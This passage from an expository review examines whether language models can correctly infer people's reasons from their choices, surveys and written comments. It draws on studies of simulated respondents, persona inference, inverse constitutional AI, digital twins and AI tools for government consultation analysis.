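| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 |

The average is nearly right because the errors for Republicans and Independents partly cancel. Someone who saw only the average and asked the model why owners object would get an explanation of a pattern that the model got wrong for two of the three groups.

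Cai and colleagues also had three of the models give reasons, either before or after choosing. The table shows how often each model's choices differed from those it made without giving a reason. Each run involved some randomness, so a few differences would occur anyway.

| Model | Reason after choice | Reason before choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
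| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Writing the reason first clearly changed many of Qwen's and Gemma's choices. The effect is less clear for Phi, because it also changed its choices often when the reason came afterwards. People's preferences can also shift when they analyse their reasons, as the students' ratings of jam did.

The order of the two instructions also changed the reasons. When the reasons came first, Qwen and Phi mentioned distance over 30 percentage points more often, and Qwen mentioned affordability 15 points less often. A researcher could therefore report that simulated residents care mainly about distance, or somewhat more about affordability, depending on the order. The study includes no human explanations, so it can't show which order gives the more realistic answer.

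Other research gives reason to doubt models' political reasons but doesn't test them directly. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with respondents to a large American election survey. They doubted the reasoning behind the models' answers and found that the models represented subgroups poorly and were very sensitive to prompt wording. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested 28 models on 52 questions about social and political attitudes. The simulated people's views on different questions were much more closely linked than those of real Americans.

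If a model treats all of someone's opinions as following from one ideology, it could easily invent motives. For example, it may attribute their view on housing to that ideology when they actually dislike the traffic. Testing this would require voters' own explanations of their views, and Ma and colleagues found that such free-text data is scarce.

### Choosing between lives

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people want from life. The researchers wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and varied details such as income and age at death. They showed pairs of stories to Americans and asked which life they would rather live. They excluded people who rushed or seemed to be using AI, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and weighted the sample to resemble the adult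 population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the researchers had published any results it could have learned from.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's choices therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

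This doesn't mean that it understood individuals better. People are inconsistent, and when they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4 when it answers directly. After allowing for this noise, an average of 20.4% of people prefer the less popular life. From these figures one can work out the correlation for a model that always knew which life the majority preferred:

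(1 − 0.301) × (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 2 × 0.204) ≈ 0.38

GPT-5.4's actual correlation was about 86% of this, which the researchers take as an estimate of how often it correctly identified the majority's preference. The estimate for the version that reasoned first was 92%. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be 100%.

GPT-5.4 was good at predicting what most people would choose, and its answers were more consistent than any one person's. It didn't get noticeably better at recovering people's preferences when the researchers told it the respondent's age, gender and family situation, or even their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like money, work and risk. An account of why a particular person chose a life would need to draw on this kind of detail about them.

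The researchers also estimated how much people value a longer life or an easier job, by comparing its effect on their choices with the effect of income:

value of an attribute = effect of the attribute / effect of income

The table shows how far GPT-5.4's values were from people's, worked out from the published effects.

| Attribute | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
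| Hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

When GPT-5.4 answered directly, both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The values it put on the rest of each story, including relationships, hobbies and career, rose one for one with people's on average, and people's values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's. It is fair to call the model's answers similar to people's, though a 45% gap would matter to a government that used the figure to decide how much to spend on saving lives.

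GPT-5.4 differed most from people in its response to the order of the stories. When it answered directly, the order affected it about five times as strongly as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. People rarely notice that position on the screen affects their choices, as the stockings experiment suggested, and the model was a poor guide to that effect here.

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning could show what drives choices. They include four summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning about one pair, in which it chose a married person with meaningful work over a folk musician who never married. The summaries mention income, stability and a longer life, but none mentions the order of the stories. These reasons sound plausible, but the researchers didn't ask people why they had chosen, so we can't tell whether people would give the same ones.

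### How can the choices match when the reasons don't?

These results are compatible because a trade-off is an average across a population, whose members may have different reasons for their choices. Suppose that half of them care only about income and the other half only about living longer. The numbers in this invented example show how much each attribute raises the chance of choosing a life.

| | Higher income | Longer life |
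|---|---|---|
| People who care only about income | 0.4 | 0 |
| People who care only about longevity | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average of all people | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A model could match a population's average trade-off between income and lifespan exactly, even if nobody in that population weighs one against the other. If the model then explained a choice by writing that it weighed a higher income against a longer life, its explanation would describe nobody in the population. Real people are less extreme than this, but the affordable-housing study shows that an accurate average can hide large errors about the groups behind it.

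Explaining a choice is also a different task from making one, because a model can respond to dozens of details in a story when it chooses but has to pick out a few when it explains. GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices slightly better when it reasoned first, but the values implied by its predictions were further from people's values. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs the model's attention to the most noticeable features, while trade-offs between income and longevity depend more on intuition. This is only one interpretation, but it would explain why written reasons mention what stands out in a description, like the sunscreen's plant ingredients, even when something else matters more to the customer.

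The studies also cover different topics. People have written a great deal about marriage, money and illness, and most of them agree about which of two lives is better. They have written much less about why someone prefers one layout of a particular screen. Kuric and colleagues found that the gap between models and people was wider for complicated designs such as dashboards, and for alternative wordings of the same message, where small differences mattered.

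Finally, people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, so a model that gives different reasons could still be right. But a model needs evidence to correct a person about their own choice, and the models in the design study didn't seem to have any. They praised buttons that appear on every screen, which can't be even a hidden reason for preferring one screen to another.

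## Can a model infer reasons from choices alone?

The models that praised identical buttons were imagining people, so they had to guess both the choice and the reason. A preference pair records a choice that real people made. A model might be able to infer people's reasons from such choices alone, but this is difficult because different reasons often lead to the same choices.

### Why the same choices fit different reasons

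Researchers often describe choices between two options with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A common version looks like this:

P(A over B) = σ(w·(x_A − x_B))

Here x_A and x_B list the features of the two answers, such as length and warmth, and w lists the weight the person gives each feature. The dot means multiplying the difference in each feature by its weight and adding the results. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the total into a probability, as in the formula for choices between homes.

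Suppose the answer someone chooses is always one unit longer and one unit warmer than the other. The table shows how well three explanations fit these choices.

| What the person cares about | Weights (length, warmth) | Probability of choosing the longer, warmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only length | (1, 0) | 73% |
| Only warmth | (0, 1) | 73% |
| Both equally | (½, ½) | 73% |

The explanations fit equally well, and a thousand more pairs like these wouldn't distinguish them. Larger weights would fit even better, because this person never picks the shorter, colder answer, but (5, 0) would fit just as well as (0, 5).

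When different reasons predict the choices equally well, the model's conclusion depends on its initial assumptions. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts with a 60% probability that people care about length, 30% that they care about warmth and 10% that they care about both will end with the same probabilities. If the initial assumptions were a folk theory of motives, the model's account will repeat that theory, and the thousand choices will make it look well supported. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to tell the reasons apart.

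A new pair can help if one answer is longer but colder:

| What the person cares about | Probability of choosing the longer, colder answer |
|---|---|
| Only length | 73% |
| Only warmth | 27% |
| Both equally | 50% |

A single choice between a longer answer and a warmer one is weak evidence of a person's reasons. Someone who cares only about length is about 400 times as likely to pick the longer answer in eight out of ten such pairs as someone who cares only about warmth, but only about six times as likely as someone who cares about both equally. Ruling out a mixture of reasons therefore takes more choices.

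The model also can't give weight to a feature that nobody listed. If the longer, warmer answer always appeared at the top of the screen, its position would explain the choices as well as its length or warmth would.

### Persona inference

Balepur and colleagues tried to infer the reasons for single choices, a method they call persona inference. They gave nine models a prompt with two answers, one labelled "Chosen" and the other "Rejected", and five examples they had written by hand. They asked for one short sentence describing the user that explained why the user picked one answer over the other. They also told the models to leave out specific details of the answers, since a persona that just repeated the chosen answer would be useless.

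The researchers took 300 pairs from each of four datasets:

- **BeaverTails** has questions asking for advice, some on sensitive subjects such as privacy and politics.
- **Anthropic HHH** has conversations with an AI assistant.
- **Stanford Human Preferences** has questions from Reddit, where the "chosen" answer is the comment with more upvotes.
- **Mnemonic** has memory aids for learning vocabulary.

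The label for each Reddit pair came from many people's votes, so there was no individual whose motive a model could have identified. The instructions, however, described a user who had compared two comments and chosen one.

To score a persona, the researchers showed GPT-4o the persona and the two answers, then asked which answer that person would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended answer. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model, scored 91%. GPT-4o seems to have been a reasonable judge, since it agreed with three PhD students on 90% of 100 sampled judgments.

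A high score means the persona fits the choice. In the pizza example, "avoids meat", "likes enthusiasm" and "likes short answers" would probably all lead GPT-4o to pick "Pizza!". All three would count as accurate, even if the person just tapped the top answer.

The researchers also ran every pair with the labels swapped, so the models had to explain a preference for the answer that people had rejected. Llama's accuracy was only six percentage points lower. Like the participants in the choice blindness experiments, the models could explain the opposite choice almost as well as the real one. Because a reason for the opposite choice passes the test nearly as often, passing can't show that a reason is right. The 91% therefore measures how plausible the reasons were, not whether they were people's actual reasons. The personas for real choices may still be right.

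Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they lack ground truth. They wanted reasons that somebody might have, including somebody with unusual tastes. Three PhD students rated 80 of the personas and found those for both chosen and rejected answers plausible, but thought the ones for rejected answers would apply to somewhat fewer people.

The reasons also swayed models that read them. The researchers asked models which answer they preferred, then showed them the personas for both answers. Models that had favoured the chosen answer changed their verdict 36% of the time, often to a tie, and those that had favoured the rejected answer changed theirs 49% of the time.

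The personas were meant to help personalise answers, and they did. The researchers trained a small model on prompts, personas and chosen answers, then compared it with a model trained on the same kind of data without personas. Both received a persona during testing. A judging model found the persona-trained model's answers better tailored in 46% of comparisons and worse in 27%, with the rest tied. Eight students who wrote their own personas also found its answers significantly better tailored for questions from BeaverTails, though the improvement was small for the Anthropic questions.

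Training on these personas can work even if every persona is wrong about the annotator. A model trained on short answers paired with "likes short answers" learns to write briefly for people who say they like brevity, whatever the annotator's reason was. But for the memory aids, where the personas were least accurate, Balepur and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to ask people for their reasons directly.

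### Finding patterns in thousands of choices

With many choices, researchers can at least check which features of an answer go with being chosen. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets in three steps:

1. **Find how the answers differ.** They turned each answer into an embedding, as in the caricature test, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learned 32 recurring differences for each dataset. About four are active in a typical pair. This step doesn't use people's choices.
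2. **Describe the differences.** GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what set the answers apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the model's labels correlated significantly with the feature.
3. **Relate the differences to choices.** For each feature, they fitted a model much like Bradley–Terry:

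P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the amount of the feature in answer A minus the amount in answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The weight β measures how well the feature predicts choices between answers of the same length.

This removes length as a rival explanation, as long as length and the feature don't always go together. But each calculation includes only one feature besides length. If warm answers also tend to be direct, both features can appear to have influenced choices that only one of them did. The method also can't detect a preference for whichever answer comes first, because it analyses only the text and the researchers shuffled the order of the answers in the data.

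Preferences vary a lot between datasets. An informal tone made an answer more likely to win on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous chatbots, but less likely to win in PRISM, where people from many countries discussed values and controversial subjects with chatbots. A model that explained every choice of an informal answer by its tone would therefore do worse on some datasets than others.

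A model could easily invent a motive from a pattern in people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. But 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so indifference to the environment may not be the reason.

The rejected answers suggest a different reason, which is that they missed the point of the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for sustainability. Another wanted help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. In these pairs, mentioning sustainability and missing the point occur together, much as length and warmth did in the earlier example.

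Movva and colleagues think irrelevance is the main explanation. It may not be the only one, because the strength of the effect also varied significantly with annotators' politics. Researchers could separate the effects of irrelevance and politics by collecting choices on questions where sustainability is relevant, such as how to reduce a household's emissions.

### Do the patterns match the reasons that people wrote?

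Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. The method never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could compare them with its features. For each of 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The features capture many of the things people mention. For example, one annotator chose an answer about a cycling route because the list format made it easier to read, and presenting information as a list was an active feature of that pair.

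The comparison is weaker evidence of why people chose. A feature is active if the two answers differ in that respect, whether or not the difference affected anyone's choice. An inactive feature describes a difference that the pair mostly lacks, so annotators have little reason to mention it. The gap between 60.4% and 33.3% could arise simply because people write about differences they can see. A more demanding test would use only active features and check whether annotators more often mention the ones that predict choices than the ones that don't.

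The judge's instructions were also lenient, because they ignored whether a feature matched the direction of the annotator's preference. If an annotator wrote that they liked an answer's discussion of AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. That is reasonable for testing whether the method finds relevant topics. But an account with the right topic and the wrong direction states the opposite of the person's reason, as with the woman who doubted the sunscreen's plant ingredients.

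Some of the mismatches are also informative. One annotator preferred an outline for a 20-minute story because it was the most structured. The outline gave the number of minutes for each part, and the strongest feature described it as being about time management. That description is fair, but it isn't the reason the annotator gave.

Even if the reasons a model infers perfectly matched the reasons people give, those may not be the reasons behind their choices. Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson on this problem and say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices.

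Some uses of preference data don't require knowing why people chose as they did. Developers use the data to train reward models, which predict which answer people will prefer and can learn a pattern whether or not it reflects a cause. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often for harmful material. Researchers could reverse the labels on 1,000 of the most relevant pairs without knowing why each person had voted against the refusal, and doing so raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%.

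### Rules that reproduce the choices

Another approach is to ask a language model for possible reasons and keep those that predict choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named their version after constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to produce feedback for training a model. Theirs goes in the opposite direction, from the feedback to the principles:

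1. A model looks at each pair and choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups similar rules together.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, to see how often it picks the answer that people chose.
5. The method keeps the rules that get the most choices right, after subtracting the ones they get wrong, and drops rules that rarely apply.

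The aim is to find a short list of rules, c, that makes a model's choices agree with people's as often as possible:

maximise agreement(people's choices, model's choices using c), with at most n rules in c

In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues made up the choices themselves, so they knew the true reasons. They wrote rules such as preferring cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry, then created ten pairs for each rule. The method often recovered rules close to the originals. This is the most direct evidence that a model can find reasons in choices, although real people's choices are unlikely to follow three simple rules.

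The researchers also tested the method on real choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, deriving rules from 65 choices and testing them on 65 held-out ones. This is a stricter test than the one for persona inference, because a rule has to work on pairs the model hadn't seen when it proposed the rule. In one version, they reversed all the choices so that a model couldn't succeed by following its usual preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed held-out choices with the rules and 27% without them.

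Testing a rule on held-out choices can show that it fit the original pairs by luck, but it can't separate two reasons that go together throughout the dataset. For example, some of the rules for the original AlpacaEval choices favoured verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously followed such a rule. Annotators may have wanted more information, which takes more words, or length may have influenced them without their noticing. Either way, they would have made much the same choices.

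A rule is more likely to fit by luck when there are few choices. Findeis and colleagues wrote separate rules for two Chatbot Arena users, based on only 9 and 12 choices. Because they had so little data, they tested the rules on the same choices used to create them. The rules worked better for the person they described than for the other user, but this is partly to be expected from how the method selected them. A rule that has only a 50% chance of matching each choice will still match at least eight out of nine about 2% of the time, so a search through 100 such rules would find about two that seem to describe the person well.

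Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them can be said to show how a person reasoned. They are especially concerned about explanations of demographic groups' choices, since someone could pick whichever list supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning whenever it produces a list.

The method may also favour generic reasons. Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, using the top ten features or rules from each. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The rules tended to be broad, such as a preference for direct, specific answers, and they missed the pattern about sustainability. Such rules would suit almost any good answer, much like the simulated praise for a design's clarity.

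### Personas tested on other choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, focus on people with only a few recorded choices, often 5 to 15. They use the term *preference attribution* for the problem of working out why someone chose an answer.

The SynthesizeMe method starts by having a model guess which answer a person chose and explain why. The method discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. The model knows nothing about the person at this stage, and the researchers describe its reasoning as "purely speculation". The method repeats this with different sets of the person's choices and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict some of the person's other choices. A model then turns those explanations into a persona. Finally, the method selects past choices to use as examples, together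 with the model's reasoning about them.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* has a model propose a rule that could explain a known choice, while SynthesizeMe has the model predict the choice before explaining it. Both then keep the explanations that help a model predict choices.

Ryan and colleagues tested the personas on held-out choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They deliberately kept pairs that models disagreed about, which makes the task hard. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama model predicted the right choice. Guessing would score 50%.

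| What the model received | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about four percentage points for Chatbot Arena and just over one for PRISM. Personas seem to have helped the smaller model, which wrote them using instructions that the larger model had helped refine. The larger model did no better with a persona alone than with nothing, and adding a persona to the examples didn't improve its results. The examples contain written reasoning as well as choices, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. But it gives little reason to think that the larger model's personas had identified why people chose as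 they did.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what people said they wanted. Before using the chatbots, people in PRISM had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from one. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched that statement. Of the largest model's personas, 56.1% strongly matched the right person's statement, while about 46–47% strongly matched a random person's.

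The difference was statistically significant, so the personas contain some information about individuals. However, a persona that matches a stranger nearly half the time must be fairly generic. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the most common were analytical depth, structured information and curiosity about learning, which many people would happily say about themselves. The statements were also about chatbots in general, so a match doesn't show why someone chose a particular answer.

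*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 50 famous people, whose views are easier to check. GPT-4 inferred a persona from examples of each person's preferred answers, and the researchers measured how many words the persona shared with a reference description. The average overlap was 0.29 with the right person's description and 0.26 with a random person's. Counting shared words is a crude measure because the same idea can be worded in many ways. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers on the famous people's behalf, so the test partly measured whether GPT-4 could recover its own idea of them.

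### What could better choices reveal?

Choices can be good evidence of reasons when researchers design the options well. In the study of choices between homes, the researchers had picked the attributes in advance, so they knew what to look for.

Preference datasets rarely have this advantage. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only if the answers it offers differ in that respect. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions but generated the answers differently. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. Community Alignment asked one model for answers that reflected diverse values, so they differed more in content. The same person could therefore seem to care about tone in PRISM and about content in Community Alignment.

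More choices from one person can still correct a wrong assumption about them. In Community Alignment, annotators usually chose lists over prose, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose. When they gave each frequent annotator a personal weight for this one feature, based on up to 16 conversations, they predicted that person's other choices slightly better. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each extra choice, up to 15.

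Choices also depend on the situation. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiPersona* that existing methods confuse lasting traits with the circumstances of one conversation. Someone who picks a short answer while running for a train may prefer long ones at home. Their method learns traits from many people's choices and combines a person's traits with the current situation. They report that it predicts choices better than earlier methods, including SynthesizeMe and persona inference. Better predictions would show that the situation matters, but not that a learned trait is the person's reason.

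Some reasons would remain hidden even with ideal options. Suppose researchers gave the pizza chooser a hundred carefully designed choices between meals, and the person avoided meat every time. The researchers could be confident that meat mattered, but they wouldn't know whether the person objects to killing animals, follows a religious rule or dislikes the taste, because all three can lead to the same choices.

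## Does using people's own words prevent invented motives?

Someone who never chooses meat could explain in one sentence whether they object to killing animals or just dislike the taste. Researchers can give a model statements like this from interviews, surveys or written comments, then check each reason the model gives against what the person said. But the model can still add things nobody said.

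### Answering for someone after a two-hour interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. Participants then took a personality test, played games for real money, and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes.

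The researchers gave a model one person's transcript and told it to answer the survey as that person. They dropped 27 questions that repeated something from the interview, which left 150. Participants retook the survey two weeks later to show how consistently people answer.

In the original 2024 version, the interview-based simulations were about 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. Park and colleagues later repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table shows each score divided by people's own consistency.

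| What the model received | Answers it got right | Relative to people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The person's other survey and personality answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview and those answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics hardly helped, since giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The interview added nine percentage points.

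To find out why, the researchers had Claude read 200 of the transcripts and look for the answer to each survey question. It had to cite a passage that stated or implied the answer, or label the question "neither". People had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. On the rest, the simulation was still about five points more accurate with the interview than with demographics alone. Something else in the interviews must have helped, but Park and colleagues don't know what.

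The transcripts stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and people had stated just 1% of the attitude answers outright. One participant who said they didn't really trust banks had more or less answered the question about confidence in banks. For the question about the death penalty, the cited passage was a participant's description of themselves as "very liberal or progressive". That may be enough to guess their view, but it doesn't show whether they worry about executing innocent people or object to all killing. Even with a two-hour transcript, a model that gave either reason would be relying on a folk theory about liberals.

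The interviews also didn't help predict how people played the games, such as those where they could keep money or share it. The average error was 0.28 on a 0-to-1 scale with interviews and 0.27 with demographics alone. The simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choices that earn the most money. In a sharing game, the choice that earns the most is also the selfish one, so the model may have overestimated people's self-interest, how carefully they calculate, or both.

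Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model that answers as one particular person, using detailed information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins that had each person's answers to over 500 questions about subjects such as personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The researchers scored each answer with

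accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
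| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but each is still one point off.

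The twins' answers also differed less from the demographic version's (by an average of 0.132) than from the real people's (0.252). Two versions of the same model would resemble each other anyway, but the twins were closer to the demographic version than to the version that knew nothing about the person (0.175). This suggests that they relied heavily on demographics despite having much more information.

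Park and colleagues' results look much better, partly because their survey covered subjects close to the interview, such as family, religion and work. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects such as hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, where a personality test gives little information. The choice of model may matter too, although Peng and colleagues, who mainly used GPT-4.1, got no better results overall with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. When Park and colleagues ran a similar test for stereotyping, simulations given both interviews and survey answers matched the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a prediction from demographics. So detailed self-reports can outweigh a group label, at least when they cover the relevant subjects.

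A much simpler program can sometimes predict people's answers as well as a language model does. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three models fill in missing answers to two surveys about vehicles. They compared the models with a program that picks whichever answer is closest in wording and meaning to one the person has already given. The models usually did better, but in the survey on light electric vehicles, they did no better than the program when they had only 20% of a person's answers.

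All three studies score answers but not reasons. A twin could correctly answer that someone distrusts banks but attribute this to their politics, even though the person had told the interviewer about an unfair overdraft charge.

### Sorting public comments into themes

Summaries of public comments come closer to testing whether a model identifies people's reasons correctly, because researchers can compare its reading of each comment with a person's. UK government consultations sometimes receive more than 100,000 responses. Analysts traditionally read a sample, write a list of themes, and record which themes each response mentions. A theme may be a reason for someone's view, but it may also be a demand or just a topic.

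The government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult that uses language models for both steps, with officials approving the list of themes in between. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, found it generally good at assigning themes to responses in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for a consultation on disability benefits was much larger, with 125 reviewers checking 87,738 responses. It scored the tool with

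F1 = 2 × shared themes / (2 × shared themes + themes only the tool assigned + themes only the reviewer assigned)

If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4 / (4 + 0 + 1), or 0.8. The tool's average score against a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

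That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers didn't start from scratch. They saw the tool's themes and changed the ones they disagreed with. This invented example shows what can happen when two reviewers each make one reasonable change:

| Comparison | Themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and reviewer 1 | A, B and A, B, C | 0.80 |
| Tool and reviewer 2 | A, B and A, B, D | 0.80 |
| Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | A, B, C and A, B, D | 0.67 |

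The tool differs from each reviewer by one change while the reviewers differ from each other by two, so the tool will tend to score higher than a second reviewer even if it is no better at reading comments. The median review also took 19 seconds, so some reviewers may have accepted themes they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The reviewers' changes are more informative. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their judgement the tool missed a theme about three times as often as it assigned one that wasn't there. They could also mark a response "No reason given", an option the tool didn't have. The tool could assign no themes to a response, but the F1 score excluded responses where the reviewer agreed that there were none, so correctly assigning no themes didn't improve the tool's score.

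The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) shows how much the method of checking may matter. In one test, people and the tool analysed the responses separately, while in another, people started from the tool's output and corrected it.

| | Separate analysis | Correcting the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human list of themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
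| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different consultation questions, so seeing the tool's output may not explain the whole gap. The separate analysis is still the better guide to what the tool does on its own. People also disagree about themes, so a score of 0.75 isn't necessarily bad. Where the department could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, or better.

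The University of Bath reports that its tool, DECOTA, found 90% of human analysts' themes and 92% of their sub-themes in four datasets. But a tool could score that well and still add themes that nobody mentioned.

Rare reasons are hard for people to find as well. If a share p of responses gives a reason, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n responses is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

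The department recommends that analysts read 100–200 responses when they write a list of themes. A reason that 1% of people give has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 responses and an 87% chance in 200. A model that reads every response could do better, and the department's tool looks for rare themes as well as common ones. But the Incubator for AI excluded themes below 5% when it tested whether the tool ranked themes correctly, so that test can't show whether the tool missed reasons that only a minority gave.

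### Finding reasons in people's own explanations

In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) directly tested whether a model could identify people's reasons. They had 86 people in Berlin make 20 choices between gambles, and one of those choices determined each person's bonus. After each choice, people wrote how and why they had made it, typically in about 27 words.

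The researchers had listed 47 possible reasons and written each one both in words and as a mathematical rule. One of their examples is a choice between these gambles:

- **A:** a 0.1% chance of €6,000
- **B:** a 0.2% chance of €3,000

Someone who wants the largest prize should choose A, and someone who wants the best chance of winning should choose B. Someone who goes by expected value should be indifferent, because both are worth €6 on average.

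A language model, Qwen3, read each explanation and rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the person had used each reason. The researchers kept reasons rated 80 or higher and checked which gamble most of them favoured. That gamble matched the person's choice 95% of the time, counting a tie or a lack of such reasons as a coin toss.

The check can expose a reason that is clearly wrong. If someone chose B and the model attributed that choice to wanting the largest prize, the mathematical rule would point to a gamble the person didn't choose. When a reason pointed away from the person's choice, the model rated it above 50 only 2.4% of the time.

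However, the check is much weaker at exposing an invented reason that favours the person's choice. The model found a median of seven reasons per explanation, which is a lot for 27 words. Some may be different descriptions of the same idea. But suppose someone writes only that they took the safe option. The model could add that they disliked variation, wanted to avoid a loss and cared about the worst outcome, and all of these would match the choice. The researchers told the model to ignore any mention of which gamble the person chose, but the choice is usually clear from the explanation.

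The model also found "loss avoidance" in some problems where nobody could lose money. Fuławka and colleagues suggest that both people and the model treat winning nothing as a loss. This is plausible, since people do talk that way, but a motive that matches a person's choice doesn't show whether that person saw winning nothing as a loss.

A further test gives better evidence that the explanations contain something the choices don't. The researchers counted how often each reason appeared in 80% of the trials and used those counts to predict the choices in the rest. They compared this with counting every reason that fitted a choice, whether or not anyone had mentioned it. Predictions from the explanations were equally good or up to 3.5 percentage points better, and they relied on fewer reasons. The researchers measured the effective number of reasons with

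perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

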